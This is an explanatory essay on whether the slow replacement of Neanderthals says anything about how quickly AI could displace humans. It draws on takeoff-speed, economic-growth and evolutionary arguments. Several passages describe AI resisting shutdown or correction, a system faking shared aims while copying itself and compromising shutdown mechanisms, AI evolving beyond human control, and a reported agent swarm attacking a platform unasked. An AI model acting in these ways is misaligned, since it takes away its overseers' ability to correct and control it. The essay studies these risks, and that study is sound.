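# The slow replacement of earlier humans and fast displacement by AI: what the difference in speed means

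## What is being compared

### Earlier humans and AI systems

Neanderthals were a human population distinct from *Homo sapiens*, the species of everyone alive today. They lived in Europe and western Asia, made stone tools, used fire, treated severe injuries, and vanished about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* are both hominins, members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage. The Denisovans, close relatives of the Neanderthals known mainly from DNA, lived in Asia and disappeared at a less certain date. Writers often call these extinct populations archaic humans.

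*Homo sapiens* now occupies the regions where archaic humans once lived. Replacement here means that one hominin population disappears from a region and another occupies it, whether by competition, chance, interbreeding or violence. The replacement of Neanderthals in Europe took thousands of years.

Researchers still dispute why *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals. Possible causes include violence, diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity, competition for food and territory, climate change, inbreeding, and interbreeding that absorbed the smaller Neanderthal population into the larger *Homo sapiens* one. Several of these probably acted together on a population that was already small. Interbreeding certainly happened, since people with ancestry outside Africa carry roughly 1 to 4 percent Neanderthal DNA. Replacement did not always favour *Homo sapiens*. In Southwest Asia, *Homo sapiens*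 seems to have taken over from Neanderthals around 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals returned from about 80,000 years ago and held the region until about 55,000 years ago.

Displacement by AI means that humans lose work, decision-making, resources or control to AI systems. Extinction is the extreme case. If a country's banks, courts and army ran on automated decisions that no official could overrule, its people would have been displaced even though they were still alive. AI capability changes within years, so a person can live through several stages of displacement in one working life.

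### The argument from apes to AI

The comparison usually starts with living apes. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that human survival would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence, a system that far surpasses people in general reasoning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves.

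In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from the book, Russell uses the apes to answer the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, he says, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not help chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it, or the species that humans have already wiped out.

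The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the reasoning a more general form. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species argument": AI systems could become more capable than people at the very tasks by which people control the world, and humanity would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks about as well as people can.) Put together from Russell and Ngo, and widened to take in earlier humans, the argument runs as follows:

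1. Humans control what happens to other species mainly because of their cognitive abilities, which let them coordinate complex societies and build technology.
2. A less capable population that shares the world with a more capable one keeps its territory and its future only so far as the more capable one leaves them alone. Gorillas and chimpanzees are the living examples. Neanderthals may be an extinct one.
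3. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems will act autonomously, in pursuit of large-scale goals that conflict with human goals.
5. Therefore, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that AI systems will gain control of humanity's future.

Russell argues from apes and Ngo from the standing of humans among species in general. Adding Neanderthals to the comparison is a reconstruction, and it rests on weaker evidence. Human dominance over gorillas is observable today, whereas the claim that Neanderthals lost to a more capable rival is one hypothesis among several. If they died out because of a changing climate or chance events in a small population, they are not an example of what the second premise describes. The episode in Southwest Asia also casts doubt on the claim, because Neanderthals would probably not have retaken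 the region from a rival with a firmly established advantage in ability.

Even the version with apes has gaps. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Greater intelligence may bring dominion only above some threshold, or only when a species can accumulate culture and technology. A single human without education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith still likes the argument as an intuition pump. In a later essay, he reduced it to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary, while warning that the logic is very far from airtight.

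Ngo is most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves and least confident that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that he may have relied too heavily on human analogies for the second claim, since humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as through intelligence. The same doubt applies to the comparison with Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Both were products of natural selection and needed food, territory and offspring, so their interests already conflicted, whereas a conflict with AI would have to arise from the goals that training produces.

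### Where time enters

None of the premises about capability and competition contains a date or a rate. A rival could satisfy them whether it took ten years or ten thousand to become dominant. Carlsmith says that the main arguments in his own, more detailed case also do not require the relevant systems to arrive within any particular period. He chose 2070 as a horizon so that he and his readers could expect to see his claims confirmed or refuted. In the public debate, too, arguments on very different timescales reach similar conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records six speakers who argue that AI will make humans obsolete and become their successor species. Two speakers argue that machines will outlast fragile biological humans over cosmological time because machines can repair themselves and hibernate.

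Time matters to the argument because its conclusion includes the qualification "without a concerted effort to prevent it", and such an effort takes time. When Ngo restates the argument at the end of his report, he says the loss of control depends on four factors, all of which affect whether people could respond: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, the constraints on their deployment, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

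Carlsmith's most serious objection to the ape comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans can control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Bostrom likewise says humanity's one advantage is that "we get to build the stuff". But this advantage helps only if people use it before the outcome is fixed.

Russell makes the point with an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose to start work in 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to develop. When to start worrying, he argues, depends on the date of the danger and also on the time needed to prepare a solution. A general rule, the response condition, follows from this. A threatened group can save itself only if it can notice the threat, decide what to do and do it before the loss becomes irreversible:

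*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the loss is irreversible*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a society needs five years to recognise a threat, ten to agree on a policy and ten to carry it out, or 25 years in all. The same society could respond in time to a loss that becomes irreversible after 40 years, but not to one that becomes irreversible after 15. Adding the stages together is a simplification, since people can start to act while they are still arguing, and preparing before the threat appears shortens every stage. Responding in time does not guarantee rescue either, because the response may be the wrong one.

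A group can fail the condition in four ways. It may never notice the loss, for instance because it is spread over so many generations that each takes the world it was born into as normal. It may notice but never agree on a response. It may agree but lack the means to respond. Russell argues that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine, because the machine would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps against it. Finally, the group may be able to respond but run out of time. A slower threat helps by itself only in this last case. A group that will never notice the loss, or that has no means of defence, gains nothing from an extra thousand years unless it uses them to learn to detect the loss or to develop a defence.

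Displacement can also become irreversible well before any visible catastrophe. Bostrom expects that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so the deadline for preventing harm would be its creation. A small hominin population could likewise have passed the point of recovery long before its last member died.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

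Bostrom's terms are the standard ones for discussing how long the right-hand side of the condition might be. He calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence the "takeoff". Strong superintelligence is a level of intelligence vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He separates how long the takeoff will last from how long human-level AI will take to arrive, so someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that the takeoff will last a weekend.

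| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in sequence, train new experts, organise campaigns, negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems to the new problem, with too little time to develop new ones or to solve hard coordination problems |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place, or take some very simple step such as one planned in advance |

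Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, the game could be lost before anyone notices anything unusual. A moderate takeoff lasting a few months could be kept secret by a small group of insiders, in which case everyone else would notice only after most of that time had passed.

Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. He models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). He expects the effort to rise steeply once AI systems contribute much of it themselves, and the resistance to be low at the critical stage. He admits that such a fast change has no historical precedent, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter,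 calls the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book and disagrees with it. Much of the dispute is about whether AI would soon drive most of its own improvement or would keep drawing on the work of the wider world. Even the more gradual scenarios now under discussion take years, not centuries, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk.

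Neanderthal replacement took millennia, longer than even Bostrom's slow category of takeoff, which stops at centuries. Takeoff is also a change in what the best AI systems can do, whereas replacement is a change in who lives where. People could lose jobs and decision-making to AI well before any takeoff begins, or keep them for some time after it ends, so the length of a takeoff is at best a rough guide to how long people have to respond.

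### Continuous change can be fast

Continuous change has no sudden jumps, but it can still be fast. People often hear "continuous" as "slow". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates the two ideas. The case for AI risk appears to have shifted from a single system's ultra-fast intelligence explosion towards more moderate scenarios, and the paper argues that part of this shift is only a loss of confidence in one kind of jump.

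Growth can be fast without any sudden jump. In an example from AISafety.info, effective computing power grows tenfold every year. Within ten years it would rise ten-billion-fold, from the equivalent of one human to that of all humans.

Plans for AI safety sometimes assume that progress will be continuous but could still be fast. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the premises behind a technical safety report, assumes there will be no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort increase continuously. It also warns that AI could speed up AI research itself and leave "very little calendar time to notice and react to issues". Continuity guarantees that there will be intermediate systems to examine, but not that people will have long to examine them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world may have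 to settle major questions much faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

### Three questions about speed

If the replacement of earlier humans over millennia and displacement by AI over years are different kinds of process, the fate of the Neanderthals may not be evidence about AI at all, even if the argument from apes is sound.

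Speed makes displacement more dangerous because a faster process becomes irreversible sooner, while a society that needs 25 years to respond still needs 25 years.

Fast displacement may be easier to resist than slow displacement, because people who live through it can compare the present with what they remember. They may notice the change, agree about it and act sooner than people who face a loss too slow to see.

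## The view that the difference in speed breaks the comparison

The case for treating hominin replacement and displacement by AI as different kinds of process is a reconstruction from sources that are mostly about gorillas, dogs and natural selection in general, not Neanderthals.

### Blind selection and deliberate design

Replacement among hominins worked through births, deaths and migration. A population that raises slightly more children to adulthood than its neighbours can greatly outnumber them after hundreds of generations. If two populations start out equal and one grows 1 percent more per generation, then with generations of 27 years it will outnumber the other by a hundred to one after about 12,500 years. Nobody has to plan this, and people living through it could not tell so small an advantage from an ordinary run of good or bad years.

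AI systems become more capable because people design them, pay for the computers that train them and put them to use. These people belong to the species that stands to lose control. Neanderthals, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, had no say in the evolution of *Homo sapiens*. Campanella (2024), in *AI Risk Management Navigating Myths and Realities*, draws the same contrast with gorillas. Their ancestors gave rise to the human lineage "by pure chance", whereas people risk making a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design".

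The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue from this contrast in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argues that competing AI systems meet all three, and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

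Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the conditions too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, so the conditions alone do not determine whether selfishness will result. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the typical Darwinian case, variations are small and undirected, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and nobody chooses the survivors. In AI development, engineers make large changes and sometimes start from scratch, companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and people who partly understand the systems decide which ones to keep. The last difference matters most, because even if the variations were random, the result would still depend on what those people wanted.

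They judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. By the same test, every hominin population was wild, because no one else controlled its reproduction.

The difference in mechanism therefore weakens the comparison, and the difference in speed is only a sign of it. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within years although no one wants them to, while people have guided the evolution of dogs over a far longer time. Speed alone doesn't show whether a process is deliberate, so the fast pace of AI is by itself the wrong reason to reject the comparison with Neanderthals.

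### Reassurance or alarm

Some people who think the comparison fails conclude that there is no reason for alarm, while others conclude the opposite. For the first view, Boudry and Friederich cite the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argue that AI will lack a human-like drive for dominance because it will not be a product of natural selection.

The other conclusion is that the comparison understates the danger, because humans would be in a worse position than the Neanderthals were. Hendrycks stresses in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* that biological evolution is slow. AI systems can go through generations far faster than any organism, even a virus, so selection could give them complex new traits very quickly. They would also start with abilities that evolution took billions of years to produce.

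The failure of the comparison does not show that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Either conclusion needs a further premise about who will steer AI development and how well.

The selection of AI systems is reassuring only if people steer it well. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. Selection can also produce results nobody chose. In Hendrycks's example from TIME, platforms keep the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinue the others, so the most addictive ones survive.

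An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this seems to assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks, who derives selfishness from natural selection, but selfishness could also have another source. Staying in existence helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might resist being switched off regardless of how it was produced. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as outside the scope of their paper.

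The alarming conclusion depends on the opposite premise, that people lose control of which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich say AI would then have "gone feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They argue that AI able to evolve could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry, who discusses their work in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks such a scenario is further off than they suggest. But he accepts that it would be hard to reverse, because every attempt to destroy a reproducing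 pest spares the individuals best at evading it. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

Much of the comparison would hold again for feral AI. Selection would be blind, as it was among hominins, but it would run at the speed of computers. Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent systems free of human control could well plan their own evolution, so the comparison might not hold for long.

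### The outcome and its duration

A defender of the comparison can reply that it concerns what happens when a more capable population lives beside a less capable one, however long the process takes. In an online exchange about AI takeover, one participant gave reasons to doubt that AI systems would seize power by force: violence brings losses, trade often brings greater benefits, and the systems would not act as a single bloc. The other answered that the same was true of *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. The Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, peaceful trade might have been safer than fighting, and no single human commanded the rest, yet the Neanderthals died out. Takeover also does not require one violent event. AI systems could compete with people for land and energy, and their numbers could grow much faster.

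The sceptic replied by separating two claims:

1. When two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence.
2. When two populations live side by side, the more intelligent one will by default develop goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless it shares the other's values.

The sceptic accepted the weaker claim but denied that the Neanderthal case supports the stronger one, which many people worried about AI hold. The sceptic also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak. The defender had offered the analogy as one reason among several and called it neither perfect nor conclusive.

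Neither claim specifies a duration, so the reply answers an objection based on speed alone. But it defends only the claim that such things sometimes happen, and that claim depends on *Homo sapiens* having caused the extinction, which researchers dispute. The objection about mechanism also remains, since people still have some influence over the goals AI systems will have.

Duration may also affect what remains of the displaced group. Neanderthals left DNA in living people because the two populations had many generations to interbreed. The sceptic in the exchange suggested that humanity's best hope in the long run might likewise be to merge with AI, but a displacement that took only years would leave little time for that.

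### Hanson's growth modes

Another reply is that the two processes do run at very different speeds, but that this is unsurprising. Major transitions in human history have come faster and faster, so a slow early case does not predict a slow later one. The standard figures come from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

Hanson began with estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce. No one recorded it for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He then searched for the exponential curves that fitted these points with the smallest error. An exponential curve doubles in a constant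 time, and Hanson calls each curve a growth mode.

He tried two models. One simply adds four exponentials together. The other, which he prefers, joins three with a formula that lets a transition be sudden or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, then

*total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. The closer *a* is to zero, the more gradual the switch. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He explains the difference by saying that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

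| Growth mode | Doubling time, three-mode model | Doubling time, four-term model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Intermediate term, from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. The three-mode model predicted that this doubling time would fall towards 6.3 years.

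In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson rounded the economy's doubling time to a quarter of a million years before farming, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Farming sped growth up about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, in each case less time than the old economy needed to double. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubled every week to every month. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines that could do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

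### A trend from two jumps

Three modes provide only two jumps to extrapolate from. Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, although he concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. In the three-mode model, these jumps imply a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term model fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, but it implies a doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. The data therefore do not settle how short the next doubling time will be.

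Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-term model forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode model forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, though it estimated the new doubling time almost exactly, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models predict the timing of a change less reliably than the growth rate that follows it.

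The early data are weak as well. Hanson calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one widely used set of population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series has no estimate between about 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, which includes the period that matters most here, when the Neanderthals vanished. At his foraging rate, world output would have risen by less than 2 percent in 5,000 years. His model tracks total hominin output, so one population could replace another without changing that total.

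Growth may not have come in separate modes. One respondent to Garfinkel objected that three exponentials need many more adjustable numbers than a model of steadily accelerating growth and still fit the data after 1500 badly. David Roodman had built such an accelerating model, in which the growth rate is *s × y^B*, where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential when *B* is zero and speeds up as the economy expands when *B* is positive. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Yet in his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past. He knew of no simple theory that would explain them.

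Recent growth does not support the forecast either. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts the last half-century very significantly behind the long-run trends. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern. He still calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess in *A note on historical economic growth*. Hanson (2000) himself wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" another, much faster mode within a century, in the abstract of a later version of the paper.

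The speed objection can be answered without this forecast, because large changes do not always happen at the same pace. Karnofsky regards it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. The slow replacement of Neanderthals therefore does not imply that displacement by AI will be slow. This variation in pace does not show that displacement by AI will be fast either, and some researchers expect AI's effects to take decades for reasons unrelated to prehistory.

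### Evolution as evidence about AI speed

Some forecasters use evolution to estimate how quickly AI will improve. They argue that evolution had some property, that AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way, and that AI development will therefore probably have that property too. The conclusion depends mostly on the second claim, which usually gets the least support.

In the best-known example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, observes that humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees over a short evolutionary distance. This suggests to him that a modest improvement in a mind can suddenly make it much more capable, and that AI might leap in the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that evolution began to select strongly for the relevant abilities only late, so the apparent leap reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for.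 Developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage, so he expects smoother progress. Boudry and Friederich use the same difference between blind and deliberate selection to argue about AI's motives, while Christiano uses it to argue about how smoothly AI will progress.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the leap, we cannot use evolution to work out how many years it would take. The human and chimpanzee lineages have been separate for roughly 7 million years, or 1.3 percent of the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. The same share of AI's seventy-year history is about eleven months. If we count instead from the first life, 3.4 billion years ago, the share is 0.2 percent, or about seven weeks of AI's history. Biology gives no reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

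Comparisons of computation avoid this problem, because an operation counts the same in a Cambrian nervous system as in a modern chip. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems, from the earliest animals to modern humans, performed a total of roughly 10^41 operations. This is a plausible upper limit on what people would need to reach human-level AI, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. A much lower benchmark is the 10^24 or so operations that one brain performs while a person grows up. The largest AI training runs had reached that amount by the end of 2021 without transforming the economy. The two benchmarks are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and the time needed to get from one to the other depends on chips, money and better algorithms, which evolution provides no information about.

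The mere fact that evolution produced human intelligence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only planets where intelligence arose have anyone to ask how difficult it was, so observers would find that it had arisen on their own planet even if this almost never happened.

### What survives the change of timescale

| Inference | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable population can displace another without a plan or a single decisive war | Yes, as a possibility | Duration plays no part in it, though the cause of Neanderthal extinction remains in dispute |
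| Displacement by AI could be fast even though hominin replacement was slow | Yes | Economic change has already sped up enormously since the foraging era |
| Evolution's total computation sets a rough upper limit for human-level AI | Yes, loosely | The limit is a number of operations, not of years |
| Displacement by AI will take many generations | No | Births and deaths set the pace for hominins but do not set it for AI |
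| AI will seek dominance because evolved species do | No, unless AI escapes human control and evolves blindly | People currently choose which systems to build and keep |
| Humans will have as little influence over AI as Neanderthals had over *Homo sapiens* | No | People design and deploy AI, though they may do it badly |
| The next growth mode will double the economy within weeks | No | It rests on two or three jumps, and a model that fits almost as well allows four years |
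| AI is safe because it did not arise as hominins did | No | A failed comparison is not evidence of safety |

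## The view that speed makes displacement more dangerous

The argument that speed is dangerous rests on the response condition and does not depend on whether AI resembles a hominin. In the invented example from earlier, a society needed 25 years to respond to a loss that became irreversible after 40. If technology moved ten times faster, the loss would become irreversible after four years. The society would have to do 25 years of work in under four, or have started long before.

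### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this view in a March 2025 Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of the century from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

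If thinking and talking sped up along with everything else, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger comes from the parts of life that stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development and would feel more pressure to act quickly. Many institutions also run on fixed schedules, and societies usually learn by trial and error over decades.

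MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would struggle to make decisions quickly enough to keep up with fast progress. They also expect great benefits from fast progress, and do not claim that it is worse overall than slow progress.

### The estimate behind the decade

To show that such a decade is likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Their argument has five steps:

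1. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
2. Running an AI model at a given level of ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run models on. They could therefore run about 25 times as many AI workers each year.
3. Growth of 25-fold is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the growth rate of human research.
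4. AI will fairly probably match the whole human research effort within a decade or two. From then on, total research effort will grow at close to the AI rate.
5. A century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. This figure allows for discoveries becoming harder to make and for researchers duplicating one another's work.

They then estimate how far AI research effort could grow in the ten years after it matches the human effort.

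| Growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10-million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10-million-fold | 100-trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. The aggressive case includes a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce the next systems. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, and this holds through many doublings. If the second generation of AI researchers achieves a smaller gain than the first, the acceleration fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating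 loop at about even.

They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold because research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that nobody can speed up. Even their conservative case is a thousand times that. (Their closing summary gives that case as ten-billion-fold, which does not match their table, but the table's smaller figure is enough.) They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

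The margin is so large that moderate errors in the growth rates would not change the conclusion, but a failure at the fourth step would. If AI remained unable to do some essential part of research, the humans doing that part would limit the pace of all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could by themselves supply the century of progress, even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. AI systems could also re-analyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful experiments.

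That answer supports fast progress on average, but safety also depends on which technologies arrive first. Even if the science behind a new biological weapon advanced ten times faster, a vaccine that needs trials in people would take nearly as long as it does now.

### Losses that become permanent early

Some of what faster research produces could make a loss very hard to reverse, though the research does not by itself take anything away from people. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can desert or rebel. An automated army and civil service that obeyed one person would remove this check, and their loyalty could be copied from one generation of machines to the next. If economic growth kept accelerating, a country with a small lead could also pull so far ahead that its rivals never caught up.

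Forethought describes a similar problem with AI takeover. Developers can currently withdraw a faulty model, much as a car manufacturer recalls a faulty car. But a more capable system that only pretended to share its developers' aims could make many copies of itself and compromise the systems meant to shut it down before the developers discovered the pretence.

Advanced AI could also help people respond, perhaps by detecting threats sooner and drafting better policies. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people can make good decisions. People could avoid this limit by letting AI systems decide for them, but that would also be displacement, since people would have given up making decisions in order to protect everything else. Some measures also have to come early. For example, an agreement to share power after AGI arrives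 is feasible only if people work on it before the intelligence explosion starts.

### Small steps at high speed

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled AI takeoff, argues that steady progress offers little protection. He was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who was reassured by the gradual improvement between versions of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Alexander imagined AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI capable of destroying the world in the 2040s. Davidson also expected continuous progress, but he thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from being as good as human experts to being able to easily overpower humanity.

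His reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations. If training lasted four months, the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. GPT-4 needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The same chips could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

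As models grow, the computation needed to train them rises faster than the computation needed to run them. A model with ten times the parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), trained on ten times the data, takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. The company that trained it could therefore run ten times as many tasks at once. After two such increases, it could run about 30 million. Davidson supposes that this model is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. A company with a few hundred researchers would then have the equivalent of tens of millions of them.

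Research would not necessarily go 100,000 times faster, because the new researchers would need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking, and many would duplicate one another's work. Davidson says the actual speed-up is hard to know and gives "less than a year" as his best guess. He also expects less capable systems to speed up research before that point, and notes that companies could decide not to use AI this way.

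A society that needed five years to respond might manage it in Alexander's scenario but would have no chance in Davidson's.

To illustrate what such a pace might feel like, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the 500 years feel like five. In February of the first year, Henry VIII breaks with Rome. The Spanish Armada sails in September, yet in December people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March and the telephone in July. The Wright brothers fly in November, and the First World War begins the next month. If this person took what felt like six months to form an opinion about railways, half a century would have passed.

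Kokotajlo describes a world with billions and eventually trillions of AI systems that think and act at least a hundred times faster than people. Fast thinking alone would not make bridges or crops appear a hundred times faster, so the illustration probably overstates how quickly the physical world would change. Even so, every human in a world run at AI speed would be in the position of the slow observer, unlike the real English of 1840, who could keep up with their railways and regulate them.

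### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the speed of AI is a reason to slow it down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

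He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since roughly that summer. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

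Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he says a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to prevent later failures would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant faults, so researchers could use the extra time to investigate them.

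His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and have access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to set standards voluntarily while governments legislate, because AI advances quickly and laws take time.

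Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, accepts that more time for humanity to deal with AI would probably be good. But he thinks that without a coordinated global slowdown, commercial and geopolitical rivalry will keep companies and countries racing (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). Delay also means that some people die before a cure arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

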